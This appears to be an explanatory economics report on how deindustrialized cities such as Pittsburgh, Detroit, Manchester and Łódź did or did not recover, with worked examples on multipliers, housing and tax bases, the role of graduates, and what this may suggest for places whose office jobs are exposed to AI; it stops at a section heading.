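# What recoveries of deindustrialized cities suggest about places exposed to AI

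## What happened to industrial cities, and what counts as recovery

Deindustrialization is a lasting fall in factory employment in a city or a country. Every large rich economy has gone through it since about 1970. Manufacturing's share of employment across the industrial countries fell from about 28 percent in 1970 to about 18 percent in 1994, and has drifted down since. *Deindustrialization* (Ramaswamy and Rowthorn, 1997) argued that developed economies lose factory jobs as a natural consequence of their own industrial dynamism, and that trade with poorer countries had very little to do with it. The claim about trade has held up less well. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from the United States and seven other rich countries in which regions competing with Chinese imports lost factory jobs faster than other regions, and did not gain enough other jobs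 at the time to replace them.

Factories cluster, so the job losses were concentrated too. The United States lost about 350,000 steel jobs between 1977 and 1987, a small number in an economy of roughly 100 million workers. But in Beaver County, northwest of Pittsburgh, the steel jobs lost in the first five of those years equaled 6 percent of all employment, according to *Rust and Renewal* (Venkatu 2018), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study of Pittsburgh. Steel is a tradable industry, meaning it sells mainly to customers outside the city. Its wages bring in money that residents spend in local shops and restaurants, so when a mill closes, the city loses more than the mill's own jobs.

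Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli (2023), in *The World's Rust Belts*, assembled employment records for 1,993 cities in six countries and found that factory employment peaked in 1970 in the United States and the United Kingdom, in 1980 in France and Italy, and in 1990 in West Germany and Japan. Their data has only one reading per decade, so each date may be several years off. Monthly figures show that the number of American factory workers peaked in 1979. They define a city as a local labour market, an area within which most residents both live and work, which is usually a city and its commuter belt.

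After factory employment peaked nationally, it fell by 7 percent per decade in the average city in the sample, while total employment rose by 7.5 percent. The most industrial third of cities did worse. About a third of them kept up with the rest of their country, and the others fell behind.

### Four cities

Around 1900, Pittsburgh produced more than half of all American iron and steel. Its steel industry collapsed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Pittsburgh's largest private employer is now a hospital system, and its income per person was slightly above the national average in 2016, but the area has fewer people than it did in 1970.

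Detroit made cars, and its metropolitan area lost more than 75,000 car and steel industry jobs between 1977 and 1982, over three times Pittsburgh's loss in the same years. The city went bankrupt in 2013. It has steadied since, but its unemployment rate was 11 percent in May 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *Detroit’s economy a work in progress with encouraging signs* (2026).

Manchester was the commercial centre of the Lancashire cotton trade and later a large engineering city. The cotton industry shrank from the 1920s, and many of the engineering works closed in the 1970s and 1980s. Offices, flats and students have since filled the city centre. The city's population fell for decades but has grown since about 2000. Several of the old mill towns around it are still poor.

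Łódź, in central Poland, was known as "the Polish Manchester". In about eight decades it grew from a village of 4,000 into a textile city of more than half a million. Its mills failed in the 1990s, when they lost the protection of the communist economy and had to compete with cheaper Asian cloth. XYZ.pl's *Poland's IT sector faces AI shock* (2026) reports that the city has turned its red-brick factories into shopping centres and cultural venues and now looks to film, the arts and technology. Its population has nevertheless kept falling.

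### Jobs, people and pay

Has Pittsburgh recovered? Newspapers have said so for years, and so do many economists. The answer depends on what one counts.

Statistical studies usually measure recovery by total employment. Gagliardi and her co-authors call a city fully recovered if its employment has grown at least as fast as the national average since the country's manufacturing peak, and this report uses "recovery" in that sense unless otherwise noted. They chose relative growth because the six countries grew at different speeds. A city whose employment grows 10 percent is arguably worse off if national employment grows 20 percent than if it grows 5 percent.

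Measuring a city's growth against its national average can hide whether it gained or lost jobs. Employment in the average American city in the sample grew about 20 percent a decade after 1970, while in the average West German city it grew only about 1 percent a decade after 1990. Toledo, Ohio, fell 13 percentage points a decade behind the American average, and Wuppertal, just south of the Ruhr, fell 14 points behind the German one. Both count as failures of about the same size, although subtracting these gaps from the averages shows that employment grew about 7 percent a decade in Toledo and shrank about 13 percent in Wuppertal. Relative growth is a good measure of whether a city has kept its place in the national economy, but the absolute number of jobs probably mattered more to someone looking for work in Toledo.

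Pittsburgh is the best example to work through because Venkatu gives growth rates for several measures side by side. The figures below are those rates compounded over the longest periods available.

| Measure | Pittsburgh area | United States | Kept pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 1985–2015 | up about 28% | up about 54% | No |
| Population, 1980–2010 | down about 11% | up about 35% | No |
| Total personal income, 1980–2010 | multiplied by 3.7 | multiplied by 5.4 | No |
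| Income per head, 1980–2010 | multiplied by 4.1 | multiplied by 4.0 | Yes |

The last row, income per head, follows from the two above it. Pittsburgh's total income, not adjusted for inflation, grew to 3.65 times its 1980 level while its population shrank to 0.89 of its former size, and 3.65 divided by 0.89 is 4.1. For the country, 5.4 divided by 1.35 is 4.0. Pittsburgh's economy fell far behind the country's, but its average resident did about as well as the average American. It failed the employment test but passed on income per head, after a bad decade in which income per head went from 2.6 percent above the national average to 4.4 percent below.

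Part of that success may have come from shale gas rather than the city's reinvention. Income per head in Pittsburgh rose from the national average in 2005 to about 6 percent above it by 2010, as shale gas drilling grew rapidly in Pennsylvania. Mining added far more to local incomes than national trends would have predicted, while health care and education added less. Venkatu concedes that it is hard to tell whether gas caused the rise or coincided with it.

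Unemployment is an even less reliable guide. In January 1983 the rate in the Pittsburgh area exceeded 17 percent, almost 6 points above the national figure. By 1987 the gap averaged only half a point, but many of the jobless had moved away. The area's population fell by nearly 200,000 during the 1980s, or about 7 percent, the steepest decline among the country's 50 largest metropolitan areas. By contrast, Detroit's unemployment rate rose in the year to May 2026, and the University of Michigan economists attribute this largely to 2.9 percent growth in the labour force, as more residents were working or looking for work.

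Output per worker can mislead in a similar way. When a city's least productive mills close, its average output per worker rises immediately, before any of the laid-off workers have found another job.

Whether a city seems to have recovered also depends on the period measured. Pittsburgh came through the recession of 2007–09 better than most places. It lost 2.6 percent of its jobs, while the nation lost more than 5 percent, and it regained its earlier job level in under four years, while the country took almost six and a half. A report written in 2012 could fairly have called it a standout. But by the end of 2016 it had only 1.5 percent more jobs than before the recession, compared with 5 percent more nationally.

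### Which city, and whose recovery

Whether a city counts as recovered also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Michigan State University's *Detroit-Warren-Dearborn Employment* (2025) puts employment in metropolitan Detroit at about 2.05 million in 2024. The forecast quoted in City of Detroit's *Mayor Duggan's Statement on University of Michigan's Detroit Economic Outlook released today* (2025) is that the city will add 1,500 payroll jobs a year, or 0.6 percent, which implies a base of roughly 250,000. So about one in eight of the area's jobs is inside the city limits. A suburb can thrive while the municipality, which has to pay for streets and police out of its own taxes, goes bankrupt. The commuting area is the better unit for studying work, and the municipality is better for studying public services.

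The mayor's statement also reports that Detroit's population grew by 1.7 percent between 2022 and 2024, faster than Pittsburgh's. Mayors have good reason to choose flattering figures, and two years is a short time, but the growth matters after so many decades of population loss. However, the University of Michigan estimates that 34.4 percent of the city's primary earners made a living wage in 2024, compared with more than 44 percent in Cleveland and nearly 60 percent in Chicago.

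Averages over a whole commuting area also hide local differences. When unemployment in greater Pittsburgh passed 17 percent, it was just under 14 percent in the central county and as high as 27 percent in Beaver County. The recovery has been uneven too. Common Ground's *Pittsburgh's post-steel economy is a success* names Lawrenceville and East Liberty as long-depressed neighbourhoods that turned around because the new workers wanted to live there, while it is harder than ever for places with fewer attractions to stop declining.

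A place can recover even if the people who lived there when the factories closed do not. Autor and his co-authors followed individual American workers from 2000 to 2019 in areas exposed to Chinese imports. After 2010 those areas more than made up the jobs they had lost, but the share of adults in work still fell further there than elsewhere, because the adult population grew faster than the number of jobs. For example, if a city goes from 60,000 jobs for 100,000 adults to 63,000 jobs for 110,000 adults, the share in work drops from 60 to 57 percent. Few people moved away from the exposed areas. Older factory workers stayed, many of them without work, and on average the original workers never recovered. The new service jobs, which were mostly lower-paid, went largely to people entering employment for the first time.

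A government that wants to help has to decide which of these to repair. Place-based policy directs public support to a particular area instead of to people or firms wherever they are. Examples include subsidies for companies that invest in a declining region and Britain's "levelling up" programme for the north of England. A training grant that a laid-off worker can take to another city isn't place-based, because it follows the worker. If jobs come back but the former steelworkers don't get them, a place-based programme may meet its target and leave the people it was meant for no better off.

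### The cities that live on office work

Many people who left the Rust Belt, or their children, moved to cities that depended on office and technical work. Rochester Beacon's *Rochester and the looming disruption of artificial intelligence* (2025) names New York, Boston, San Francisco and San Jose among the places that flourished as the factory cities declined, and describes a study in which the labour economists Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy apply the Rust Belt's lessons to AI. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), by researchers at Tufts University, projects where in the United States people are likely to lose jobs to AI. Several of the same cities rank high, and Silicon Valley ranks worst among the major metropolitan areas. Fortune (2026) suggested that such communities could "hollow out in the same way" as Detroit.

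These projections need to be read with care because a job can be exposed to AI without being lost. AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. AI substitution is AI doing work that people were paid to do, so that fewer people are employed for the same output. A programmer whose tools write most of the code is highly exposed, but may stay busy if clients respond to cheaper software by ordering much more of it. If they order the same amount, some programmers will lose their jobs. The Tufts researchers estimate job losses as well as exposure. Their figure is 9.3 million American jobs over two to five years, with a range from 2.7 to 19.5 million depending on how fast firms adopt the technology. This is a gross loss, since it leaves out any new jobs AI might create. The omission matters because how the factory cities fared depended on what came in after the jobs were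 lost.

Outside the United States, the concern centres on IT-services hubs such as Bengaluru, Manila and Kraków, where a large share of well-paid jobs are in software, support or office work for clients elsewhere. About six million Indians work in information technology, according to The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026). Foreign companies send them software development and routine processes such as payroll, which are among the tasks AI is best placed to take over. As the headline indicates, the industry was still surviving in August 2026. Its workers make up only about 1 percent of India's workforce, but steelworkers were also a small share of America's.

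Software for a foreign bank is as tradable as steel, and selling it also supports local shops, landlords and builders. XYZ.pl compares what AI may do to Polish IT and business services with what offshoring did to factories, and expects office workers to retrain more easily than factory workers did. That may be right, since software workers are better educated than steelworkers were, but AI might also reach the jobs they would retrain for. People now ask whether cities that depend on this work would end up like Pittsburgh or like Detroit if they lost it, and whether the history of factory cities could help predict which.

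## How the loss of one industry becomes the decline of a city

Economists have measured most of the steps by which the loss of a mill or a software contract turns into a city's general decline. A shrinking industry cuts jobs, and local shops and suppliers then cut theirs. Most people who lose their jobs stay where they are. House prices fall, then tax revenue, and public services get worse or more expensive, which may drive more residents away. Each step makes the next more likely but not certain, and the evidence is much better for the early steps than for the last.

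### Exposure

How hard a national shock hits a city depends on what its people do for a living. The usual measure is the shift-share formula. It multiplies each industry's share of the city's jobs (s) by the percentage change in that industry across the whole country (g), and adds up the results:

exposure = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

Suppose a hypothetical city has 500,000 jobs, 100,000 of them in machinery. Machinery employment falls by 30 percent nationally, while employment in other industries stays level. The city's exposure is 0.20 × −30 percent, or −6 percent, which is 30,000 jobs. If machinery accounts for 4 percent of jobs nationally, the country loses 1.2 percent of its jobs.

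Economists use the national change because local figures mix the shock with local troubles, such as a badly run factory that would have closed anyway. But the formula treats every city's factories as average, so a city with the industry's newest plants will probably lose fewer than 30,000 jobs, and one with the oldest will lose more.

*Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, by Feler and Senses, measures the economic shock to an area by imports from China rather than by changes in jobs. It divides the rise in imports of each product among American commuting areas according to where the people who made that product worked, then divides each area's total by its number of workers. Between 2000 and 2007, imports rose by $4,310 per worker in the most exposed quarter of areas and by $243 in the least exposed. Providence, Rhode Island, which made toys and costume jewellery, had one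 of the largest increases.

A city can be highly specialized without being exposed. The Krugman index measures how far a city's mix of industries differs from the national one. It adds up the gaps between the local and national shares of jobs in each industry, ignoring their signs, and halves the total. In an example from an OECD chapter by Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues, a region's specialities employ 40 percent of its workers, against 20 percent in the rest of the country, so its other industries employ 60 percent against 80. The index is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2, so a fifth of the region's workers would have to change industry for it to match the country.

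That is also about the average for the regions in their study, while the most specialized ones reach 0.5 or more. The imaginary machinery city scores 0.16 if its other industries follow the national pattern, so even a city less specialized than average can lose 6 percent of its jobs to one shock. Chinese competition barely affected Washington, which specializes in government, or Orlando, which specializes in tourism.

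The process can stop here if the industry finds new customers. German manufacturers faced more imports from China and eastern Europe after 2000, but they also sold more machinery abroad. Research that Barreto and colleagues cite found that trade created more factory jobs in Germany than it destroyed. American manufacturers had no comparable rise in exports. American areas somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentile of trade exposure lost about one in seven of their factory jobs relative to areas with average exposure, compared with one in ten in western Europe.

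### The jobs that depend on other jobs

When a machinery plant closes, local suppliers lose orders and local shops lose customers. The local multiplier is the number of other local jobs that depend on one job in a tradable industry. Many papers also count the original job, so a multiplier of 2.5 in those papers means 1.5 other jobs. The figures below exclude the original job.

Enrico Moretti's 2010 estimates of how many other local jobs each manufacturing job supports are among the highest. Across 232 American metropolitan areas in the 1980s and 1990s, he found that each manufacturing job supported 1.59 others and each high-tech manufacturing job supported 4.9. Later estimates are much lower. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, put the long-run average at 0.3 to 0.8 other jobs in a local labour market, and at 0.9 to 1.0 for high-tech industries.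 Van Dijk's replication of Moretti's paper, *Local multipliers in United States cities*, found 0.84 for tradable jobs, about half of Moretti's figure for manufacturing.

Local costs may explain part of the gap. Suppose a new plant brings 1,000 jobs to a city. It bids up wages and land prices, and other manufacturers cut 250 jobs in response, so manufacturing gains a net 750. Those 750 jobs support another 750 in shops and services. Moretti's method divides the 750 service jobs by the 750 net manufacturing jobs, which gives a multiplier of 1. But the city gained only 500 jobs beyond the plant's own 1,000, a multiplier of 0.5. Bartik and Sotherland add that the method can instead understate the multiplier if manufacturers become more productive by being near each other.

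The multiplier also changes over time. *Realistic Local Job Multipliers* (2019), a policy brief by the same two economists, estimates that 100 new jobs bring 40 others almost at once and 90 after two years. Rising costs then destroy about 40 of these, leaving 50 after five years. If decline worked the same way, a city would be at its worst about two years after a closure, and cheaper land and labour would then bring back nearly half of the secondary losses. These lower costs are the main thing that slows decline at this stage, but their effect may be weaker than the figures suggest because a shrinking city keeps houses that a growing one would have had to build.

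The number of other jobs that a job supports also depends on its type. Each high-tech job supports 1.9 others in the fifth of American areas with the largest high-tech sectors, but 0.7 in areas with an average one. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economies, reports averages across studies of 1.9 for a tech job and 2.5 for a highly skilled one. I would not base a forecast for a particular city on any one of these numbers.

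Some of the damage occurs in other places, because a factory's suppliers may be hundreds of miles away. Koller and Stefanova (2025), in *Spatial Spillovers of Local Trade Shocks*, find that trade shocks spread between areas through these supply links rather than through workers moving.

### Most people stay

People move into a booming city to take the new jobs, but they seem less likely to leave a city that is losing jobs. If the unemployed quickly moved to places with more work, the city would shrink, but the share of its adults in work would soon return to normal. Notowidigdo (2020), in *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, compared 215 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2000, using a shift-share forecast of employment in each. Where the forecast was good, a further 1 percent of predicted job growth was associated with about 3.8 percent more adults of working age. Where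 it was equally bad, a further 1 percent of predicted job loss had no measurable effect on population, although that estimate is imprecise.

Pay and employment fall instead. For every $1,000 of additional Chinese imports per worker, Feler and Senses report, average household income fell by 1.5 percent relative to less exposed areas, and the share of working-age people outside the labour force rose by about half a percentage point. Barreto and colleagues followed workers as well as places, and found that moves into other industries accounted for less than 15 percent of the fall in factory employment. Moves to other regions usually accounted for even less, except in Germany. As Autor and his co-authors found in the United States, the new jobs went mostly to people entering employment. (The earnings that individual workers lose are a subject of their own.)

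When a city loses an industry, people without degrees are more likely to stay than people with them. Notowidigdo argues that this is because they lose less by staying, not because moving costs them more, which is the usual explanation. He finds that moving costs are modest and about the same for both groups. Falling rents help people without degrees more, since rent takes a larger share of a small income. Food stamps and other benefits also replace part of their lost pay, and in Notowidigdo's model these benefits explain most of the difference between the two groups.

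This explanation of why people stay is more optimistic than the usual one, but it assumes that everyone rents. A laid-off machinist who owns a house loses wealth when local prices fall, and may be unable to sell for enough to buy elsewhere. It also assumes that graduates and non-graduates care equally about other changes in the city, such as those in its schools and crime rate. If graduates care more, worse public services could explain part of their departure.

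New employers can stop the process at this point, because idle workers and lower wages make it cheaper to hire in the city. On average, new employers did eventually come to areas exposed to the import shock. New jobs in these areas outnumbered the lost factory jobs from the start in Germany, from 2013 in the United States and from 2015 in western Europe, but there was no sign of this in Canada. Barreto and colleagues caution that their method cannot show that the shock caused the later growth.

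### Houses outlast jobs

A city can add houses in a few years but takes decades to lose them. Glaeser and Gyourko (2005), in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing*, built a theory of urban decline on this difference. They start from a condition that should hold for people who are free to move:

wages + amenities − housing costs = what the same person could get elsewhere

If wages fall in a city and its amenities (whatever makes it pleasant to live in, such as good weather) stay the same, housing has to become cheaper or people will leave. Builders in a growing city keep prices near the cost of construction by putting up more houses, but nobody removes existing houses when a city declines, so prices can fall far below what it would cost to build them. A house that costs $100,000 to build may sell for $60,000, and as long as somebody will live in it at that price, the city keeps a household that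 its job market would no longer attract.

House prices are consistent with this explanation. Glaeser and Gyourko estimate that a modest new house cost about $98,000 to build in 2000, excluding land. In Detroit in 1999, the median home less than ten years old was worth $62,500. In Flint, Michigan, and Gary, Indiana, at least two-thirds of single-family homes were worth less than their construction cost in both 1980 and 1990. Across 321 American cities from 1970 to 2000, inflation-adjusted house prices fell a further 1.8 percent for each additional 1 percent of population a city lost in a decade, but rose only 0.23 percent for each additional 1 percent it gained.

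Gray and Wright, who studied a trade shock in the 1970s, also conclude that housing makes the local effects of imports and exports unequal. Notowidigdo finds the same lopsided response in population, but sees rents and house values fall in bad times about as much as they rise in good ones. Glaeser and Gyourko use the weather as the shock to test their theory, while Notowidigdo uses changes in demand for labour. Both results are consistent with houses slowing a city's loss of people.

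Cheap housing also changes who lives in the city. A graduate with offers elsewhere gives up a lot of pay to stay in a weak job market, and lower rent rarely makes up for it. A pensioner or someone with little chance of work gives up much less. Glaeser and Gyourko found that the share of a city's adults with a degree fell by an extra 0.83 percentage points for each additional 10 percent of population lost in a decade. The link disappeared once they took house prices into account, as their theory predicts. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the departure of well-paid graduates itself lowers house prices.

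They also dispute that declining cities survive because their residents are stuck, writing that "it is the homes that are fixed." In 1980, people who had arrived in the previous five years made up at least 6 percent of the population in every city they examined, including the fastest-shrinking ones. Without these arrivals, most declining cities would have shrunk more than twice as fast. This seems to conflict with Autor and his co-authors' finding that few people left the areas exposed to Chinese imports, but the studies cover different periods and kinds of area. Whether or not residents are stuck, population falls more slowly than employment.

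A city can escape decline if new jobs arrive while its houses are still fit to live in, because employers can then find workers who can afford to live nearby. The longer the jobs take to arrive, the more houses decay beyond repair. Attractive surroundings also help, since they can keep graduates who would not stay for the wages alone. Nobody builds or rebuilds a house that will sell at a loss, so in the first years of a recovery, houses may fill and prices may rise with very little construction.

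### The tax base

When a city's economy shrinks, its revenue falls, but many of its costs were set when it was larger. A water main that served 1,000 houses costs nearly as much to maintain when 200 of them are empty, and the city still owes pensions to everyone who worked for it before the decline. The council then has to raise tax rates or cut other spending, and both give residents a reason to leave. The residents who can move most easily are often the ones who pay the most tax.

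American local governments are especially vulnerable because they raise about 61 percent of their revenue themselves, and property taxes make up around 80 percent of their tax receipts. Feler and Senses measured how Chinese imports affected these governments' finances. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, home values fell by 5.4 percent relative to other areas, and the revenue per resident that local governments raised themselves fell by 2.9 percent. Spending on public housing and welfare fell by about 7 percent and on education by 0.9 percent, as poverty rose. Spending on police and fire services held steady, but property crime rose by 3.5 percent. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”*, found these results generally robust.

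There is good evidence that losing an industry damages public services, but the evidence that worse services then drive people out is weaker. The exposed areas in this research did not lose population relative to others, even though their budgets shrank. But these areas were whole commuting zones, so a family that moved from the city to a suburb would still be counted in the same zone. That family could keep its job while paying tax to a different council and using better schools. If worsening services and departures do feed each other, the effect should be strongest within a municipal boundary like Detroit's, where the city government went bankrupt.

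Glaeser and Gyourko use data on municipalities and find that decline persisted. A city that lost an additional 1 percent of its people in one decade typically lost an additional 1 percent in the next. A downward spiral would produce this pattern, but so would the slow decay of housing, and Glaeser and Gyourko leave open whether decline feeds on itself.

Money from outside can protect a city's services when its economy declines. In America most of it comes from the states, which are less able to help when the whole state is in trouble. Feler and Senses found that transfers to an area shrank when the rest of its state also faced more imports, as often happened because neighbouring places tend to make similar things. In most other rich countries local services depend less on local taxes, so the same industrial loss should damage those services less.

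### One city, two multipliers

The imaginary machinery city shows how much the outcome depends on the multiplier. It starts with 500,000 jobs and 700,000 working-age adults, so 71 percent of those adults are employed. Its government raises $1 billion a year locally. The table uses two multipliers, 0.5 from Bartik and Sotherland and 1.59 from Moretti.

| After the loss of 30,000 machinery jobs | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 1.59 |
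|---|---|---|
| Other jobs lost | 15,000 | 47,700 |
| Jobs left | 455,000 | 422,300 |
| Adults who move away | 21,000 | 35,000 |
| Share of remaining adults in work | 67% | 64% |
| House prices | down 5–11% | down 9–20% |
| Locally raised revenue | down 9% | down 15% |
| Money for services, per resident | down 12% | down 22% |

Population is assumed to fall by about a third as much as employment in percentage terms, or 3 and 5 percent. Household income is assumed to fall by half as much as the share of adults in work, or 3 and 5.5 percent, because benefits and pensions continue. The lower figure for house prices uses Glaeser and Gyourko's 1.8 percent fall for each 1 percent of population lost. The higher one uses Feler and Senses's estimate that home values fall by 3.7 percent for each 1 percent of household income lost to trade. They also estimate that locally raised revenue per resident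 falls by 2 percent for each 1 percent of income lost, and the revenue row combines this with the fall in population. Feler and Senses measured smaller shocks than this one, so the last three rows are rough.

The final row assumes that $400 million of the budget goes to pipes, roads, debts and pensions and cannot be cut. With the low multiplier, revenue falls to $912 million, which leaves $512 million for everything else instead of $600 million. To maintain services per resident, the city would have to collect about 8 percent more from the same tax base, or 15 percent more with the high multiplier, assuming the higher taxes did not cause anyone to leave.

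Under either multiplier, 30,000 new tradable jobs would bring total employment back to 500,000 if each supported as many other jobs as a machinery job had. The city would need more government jobs to do the same, 36,000 in the low case and about 62,000 in the high case, because What Works Growth reports only 0.25 private jobs for each public one. Even with employment back at 500,000, the city would not have recovered if national employment had grown in the meantime.

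## How often cities recovered, and what predicted it

About a third of the most industrial cities kept pace with their countries. Gagliardi and colleagues define a former manufacturing hub as a city whose share of jobs in factories was in the top third for its country in the year national factory employment peaked. Roughly 660 of their 1,993 cities were hubs, and employment had recovered in 34 percent of those, or about 225, by 2010.

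The share varied widely between countries. It fell in most of them when the economists defined hubs as the most industrial fifth of cities instead of the most industrial third.

| Country | Years from peak to 2010 | Recovered, top third | Recovered, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 20 | 47% | 36% |
| Italy | 30 | 39% | 35% |
| Japan | 20 | 33% | 38% |
| France | 30 | 30% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 40 | 28% | 18% |
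| United States | 40 | 17% | 6% |
| All six | | 34% | 29% |

If having many factories had made no difference, probably somewhat under half of the hubs would have beaten their country's average, since a few boom towns pull each average up. The actual rate of 34 percent is therefore better than it looks, and West Germany's 47 percent is about what one would expect if being a hub were no handicap.

The growth rates support this reading. Across the six countries, cities where the share of jobs in factories was 16 percentage points higher grew 2.7 points per decade more slowly after the peak. The same difference went with growth about 6 points slower in the United States and about 1.4 points slower in West Germany, though the West German result was too small to distinguish from chance.

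Some of the gap between countries may come from the length of their records. The two countries with the lowest recovery rates also have the longest records, and hubs tended to fall further behind as the decades passed. The German and Japanese records cover only 20 years. But record length can't explain the whole gap, since Italian hubs did better than French ones over the same 30 years.

*From steel to skills*, a short article by Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli for a general audience, puts the main result more loosely, reporting that 34 percent of the cities raised employment above its level before the decline. That is a different and usually easier test. Toledo would pass it, because its employment grew about 7 percent a decade, yet it is one of their examples of failure.

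### Similar cities, different outcomes

Cities with nearly the same dependence on factories had very different outcomes. The economists give one pair of such cities from each country. The growth figures below are percentage points per decade above or below the national average.

| Country | Fell behind | Recovered | Share of jobs in factories at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Dunkirk, −6 | Compiègne, +3 | 39% and 38% |
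| West Germany | Wuppertal, −14 | Erlangen, +7 | 46% and 47% |
| Italy | Udine, −3 | Padua, +7 | 43% and 44% |
| Japan | Ashikaga, −11 | Anjo, +6 | 44% and 46% |
| United Kingdom | Middlesbrough, −17 | Slough, +8 | 44% and 44% |
| United States | Toledo, −13 | Columbus, +1 | 39% and 35% |

Employment in the average British city grew about 4 percent a decade. Given these gaps, employment in Middlesbrough must have shrunk by roughly 40 percent between 1970 and 2010, while Slough's grew by nearly 60 percent.

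Padua has one of the oldest universities in Italy, and Columbus has Ohio State University. Udine and Padua are less than 100 miles apart, and Toledo and Columbus are in the same state, so differences in regional policy or climate are unlikely to explain much. Slough fits the university explanation less obviously, since its location just west of London, near Heathrow airport, probably helped it more than any university did. Six hand-picked pairs can't settle the matter, so the economists also compare all the cities for which they have education figures.

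### Graduates and later job growth

The graduate share is the percentage of a city's workers or residents who hold a university degree. Gagliardi and colleagues measured it in the year each country's manufacturing peaked and divided each country's cities into four equal groups. This comparison excludes Japan because it has no reliable local figures from before 2000.

In the two decades before the peak, employment grew at about the same rate in the cities with the most graduates as in those with the fewest, and the small differences could easily be chance. After the peak, employment grew faster in cities with more graduates. The gap seems to have widened at an increasing rate, although the data for the fourth decade covers only Britain and the United States.

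Cities with many graduates grew no faster than others while factories were still hiring, which is evidence against the idea that they were always going to grow faster. The economists suggest that factories of that period had little use for graduates, whereas the industries that grew later depended on them.

To put a number on the relationship, they fit an equation of this form to all the cities at once:

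job growth per decade = b × graduate share + m × factory share + other features of the city + national average

Here b is the extra employment growth per decade, in percentage points, that goes with one more percentage point of graduates among a city's workers, comparing cities in the same country with the same factory share. A straightforward comparison gives a b of 1.02. Suppose two cities in the same country each had 40 percent of their jobs in factories, but graduates made up 4 percent of workers in the first and 7 percent in the second. On this estimate, employment in the second city would grow about 3 percentage points more per decade.

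That comparison doesn't establish that graduates improved a city's prospects, because graduates choose where to live. They may have moved in the 1960s to cities that they already expected to do well.

### Distance to an old university

Economists often deal with this problem by using an instrument, something that changes the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Gagliardi and colleagues use driving distance to the nearest university that already existed 20 years before the manufacturing peak. For Britain and the United States that means a university open by 1950, too early to have been founded in response to the job market of the 1970s.

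The first step in the calculation is to estimate how the graduate share falls with distance from an old university. In the fullest version, a city 100 kilometres away had about 1.9 percentage points fewer graduates than a city right beside one. The second step is to estimate how later job growth falls with distance. Over the same 100 kilometres, the difference is about 5.7 points a decade. If distance affects growth only through graduates, the 1.9-point gap in graduates accounts for the 5.7-point gap in growth, so each extra point of graduates adds roughly 3 points of growth a decade (2.95 in the exact estimate).

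The economists emphasize this result, and it is very large. A city with a graduate share one standard deviation (3.1 percentage points) above the average would grow 9.1 percentage points faster per decade, while the average city in the sample grew only 7.5 percent per decade. But 2.95 is the highest of several estimates, all of them uncertain. The ranges below are approximate 95 percent ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

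| Method | Extra growth per decade for each point of graduates | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, same country and factory share | 1.02 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Direct comparison, also allowing for city size, urban character and high-tech factories | 1.22 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Distance to an old university, same country and factory share | 1.27 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| Distance to an old university, with all the allowances | 2.95 | 1.2 to 4.7 |

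The two rows that allow for high-tech factories also leave out France, which lacks the necessary data. For former hubs alone, the fullest version of the distance method gives 2.42 instead of 2.95.

Oddly, the method meant to correct for graduates moving to cities with good prospects gives a larger estimate of their effect than the direct comparison does. If such moves had exaggerated the effect, the correction should have made the estimate smaller. One possible reason is that census figures measure the graduate share badly, which would pull the direct estimate down. Another is that being near a university helps a city in ways unrelated to how many of its residents hold degrees.

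A university town could have grown for several reasons other than its graduates. A university is a large employer, and universities grew enormously after 1970. It may also run a hospital, attract research money or lend its name to a science park. Old university towns also tend to be pleasant, and they would have grown even without their graduates if people came to care more about pleasant surroundings. The economists acknowledge that this last possibility would undermine their method. They don't treat it as a problem if graduates made a city more attractive, for instance by supporting better schools and restaurants, because that would be part of the effect they want to measure.

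Cities near old universities weren't growing faster before the peak, which makes it less likely that founders had picked places with good prospects. The estimate also stays between 2.5 and 2.6 when the count includes only universities that existed 30, 40 or 50 years before the peak. This second check is weaker than it sounds, because the number of universities rose by only 2.6 percent between 50 and 20 years before the peak, so each version uses nearly the same institutions.

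In an American study that Gagliardi and colleagues cite, Howard, Weinstein and Yang compared counties given a normal school, a type of college for training teachers, with counties given an insane asylum. Both institutions brought a steady public payroll, but only the normal schools provided higher education. Having a regional university helped to offset the later decline of manufacturing. This is good evidence that universities help, though it doesn't separate the effect of the graduates from that of the institution either.

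It seems safe to say that cities with more graduates, or with a university nearby, grew faster after deindustrialization began. It is much less certain whether each additional percentage point of graduates came with 1 point of growth or 3.

### Where the new jobs came from

In the direct comparison, cities with more graduates lost factory jobs faster than cities with the same factory share but fewer graduates. The distance method shows either the same result or no clear effect. Any advantage these cities had came from adding jobs outside manufacturing.

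Much of that work was in what the European Union's statistical office calls knowledge-intensive services, which include research, education, finance and telecommunications. Only the British and American records are detailed enough to identify these services. In the average city in those two countries, they provided 11.6 percent of jobs in 1970, and employment in them then grew by 48 percent a decade, compared with 5 percent in other services.

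Each extra percentage point in a city's share of graduates went with growth in knowledge-intensive services that was 1.3 points a decade faster by direct comparison and 4.3 points faster by the distance method. The second estimate is uncertain, with a likely range from slightly below zero to more than 9. The average American city was only 13 kilometres from an old university, compared with 272 kilometres in France, so distance explains little of the variation in graduate shares among American cities. Distance scores 5.3 on a standard test of whether an instrument is strong enough to use, below the minimum of 10 that economists look for.

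Even the higher figure would leave much of the effect on total employment unexplained at first, because growth that is 4.3 points faster in a sector with 11.6 percent of the jobs adds only half a point to a city's total. The contribution would have risen in later decades as the sector expanded, and its workers also supported jobs in shops and restaurants. In the direct comparison, other services grew faster in cities with more graduates, which is consistent with a local multiplier, but the distance method is too imprecise to confirm this.

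The economists present Pittsburgh as the model case because its universities attracted research and technology employers. But job growth there lagged so far behind the country's that Pittsburgh would probably fail their own test of recovery.

### Why American hubs did worst

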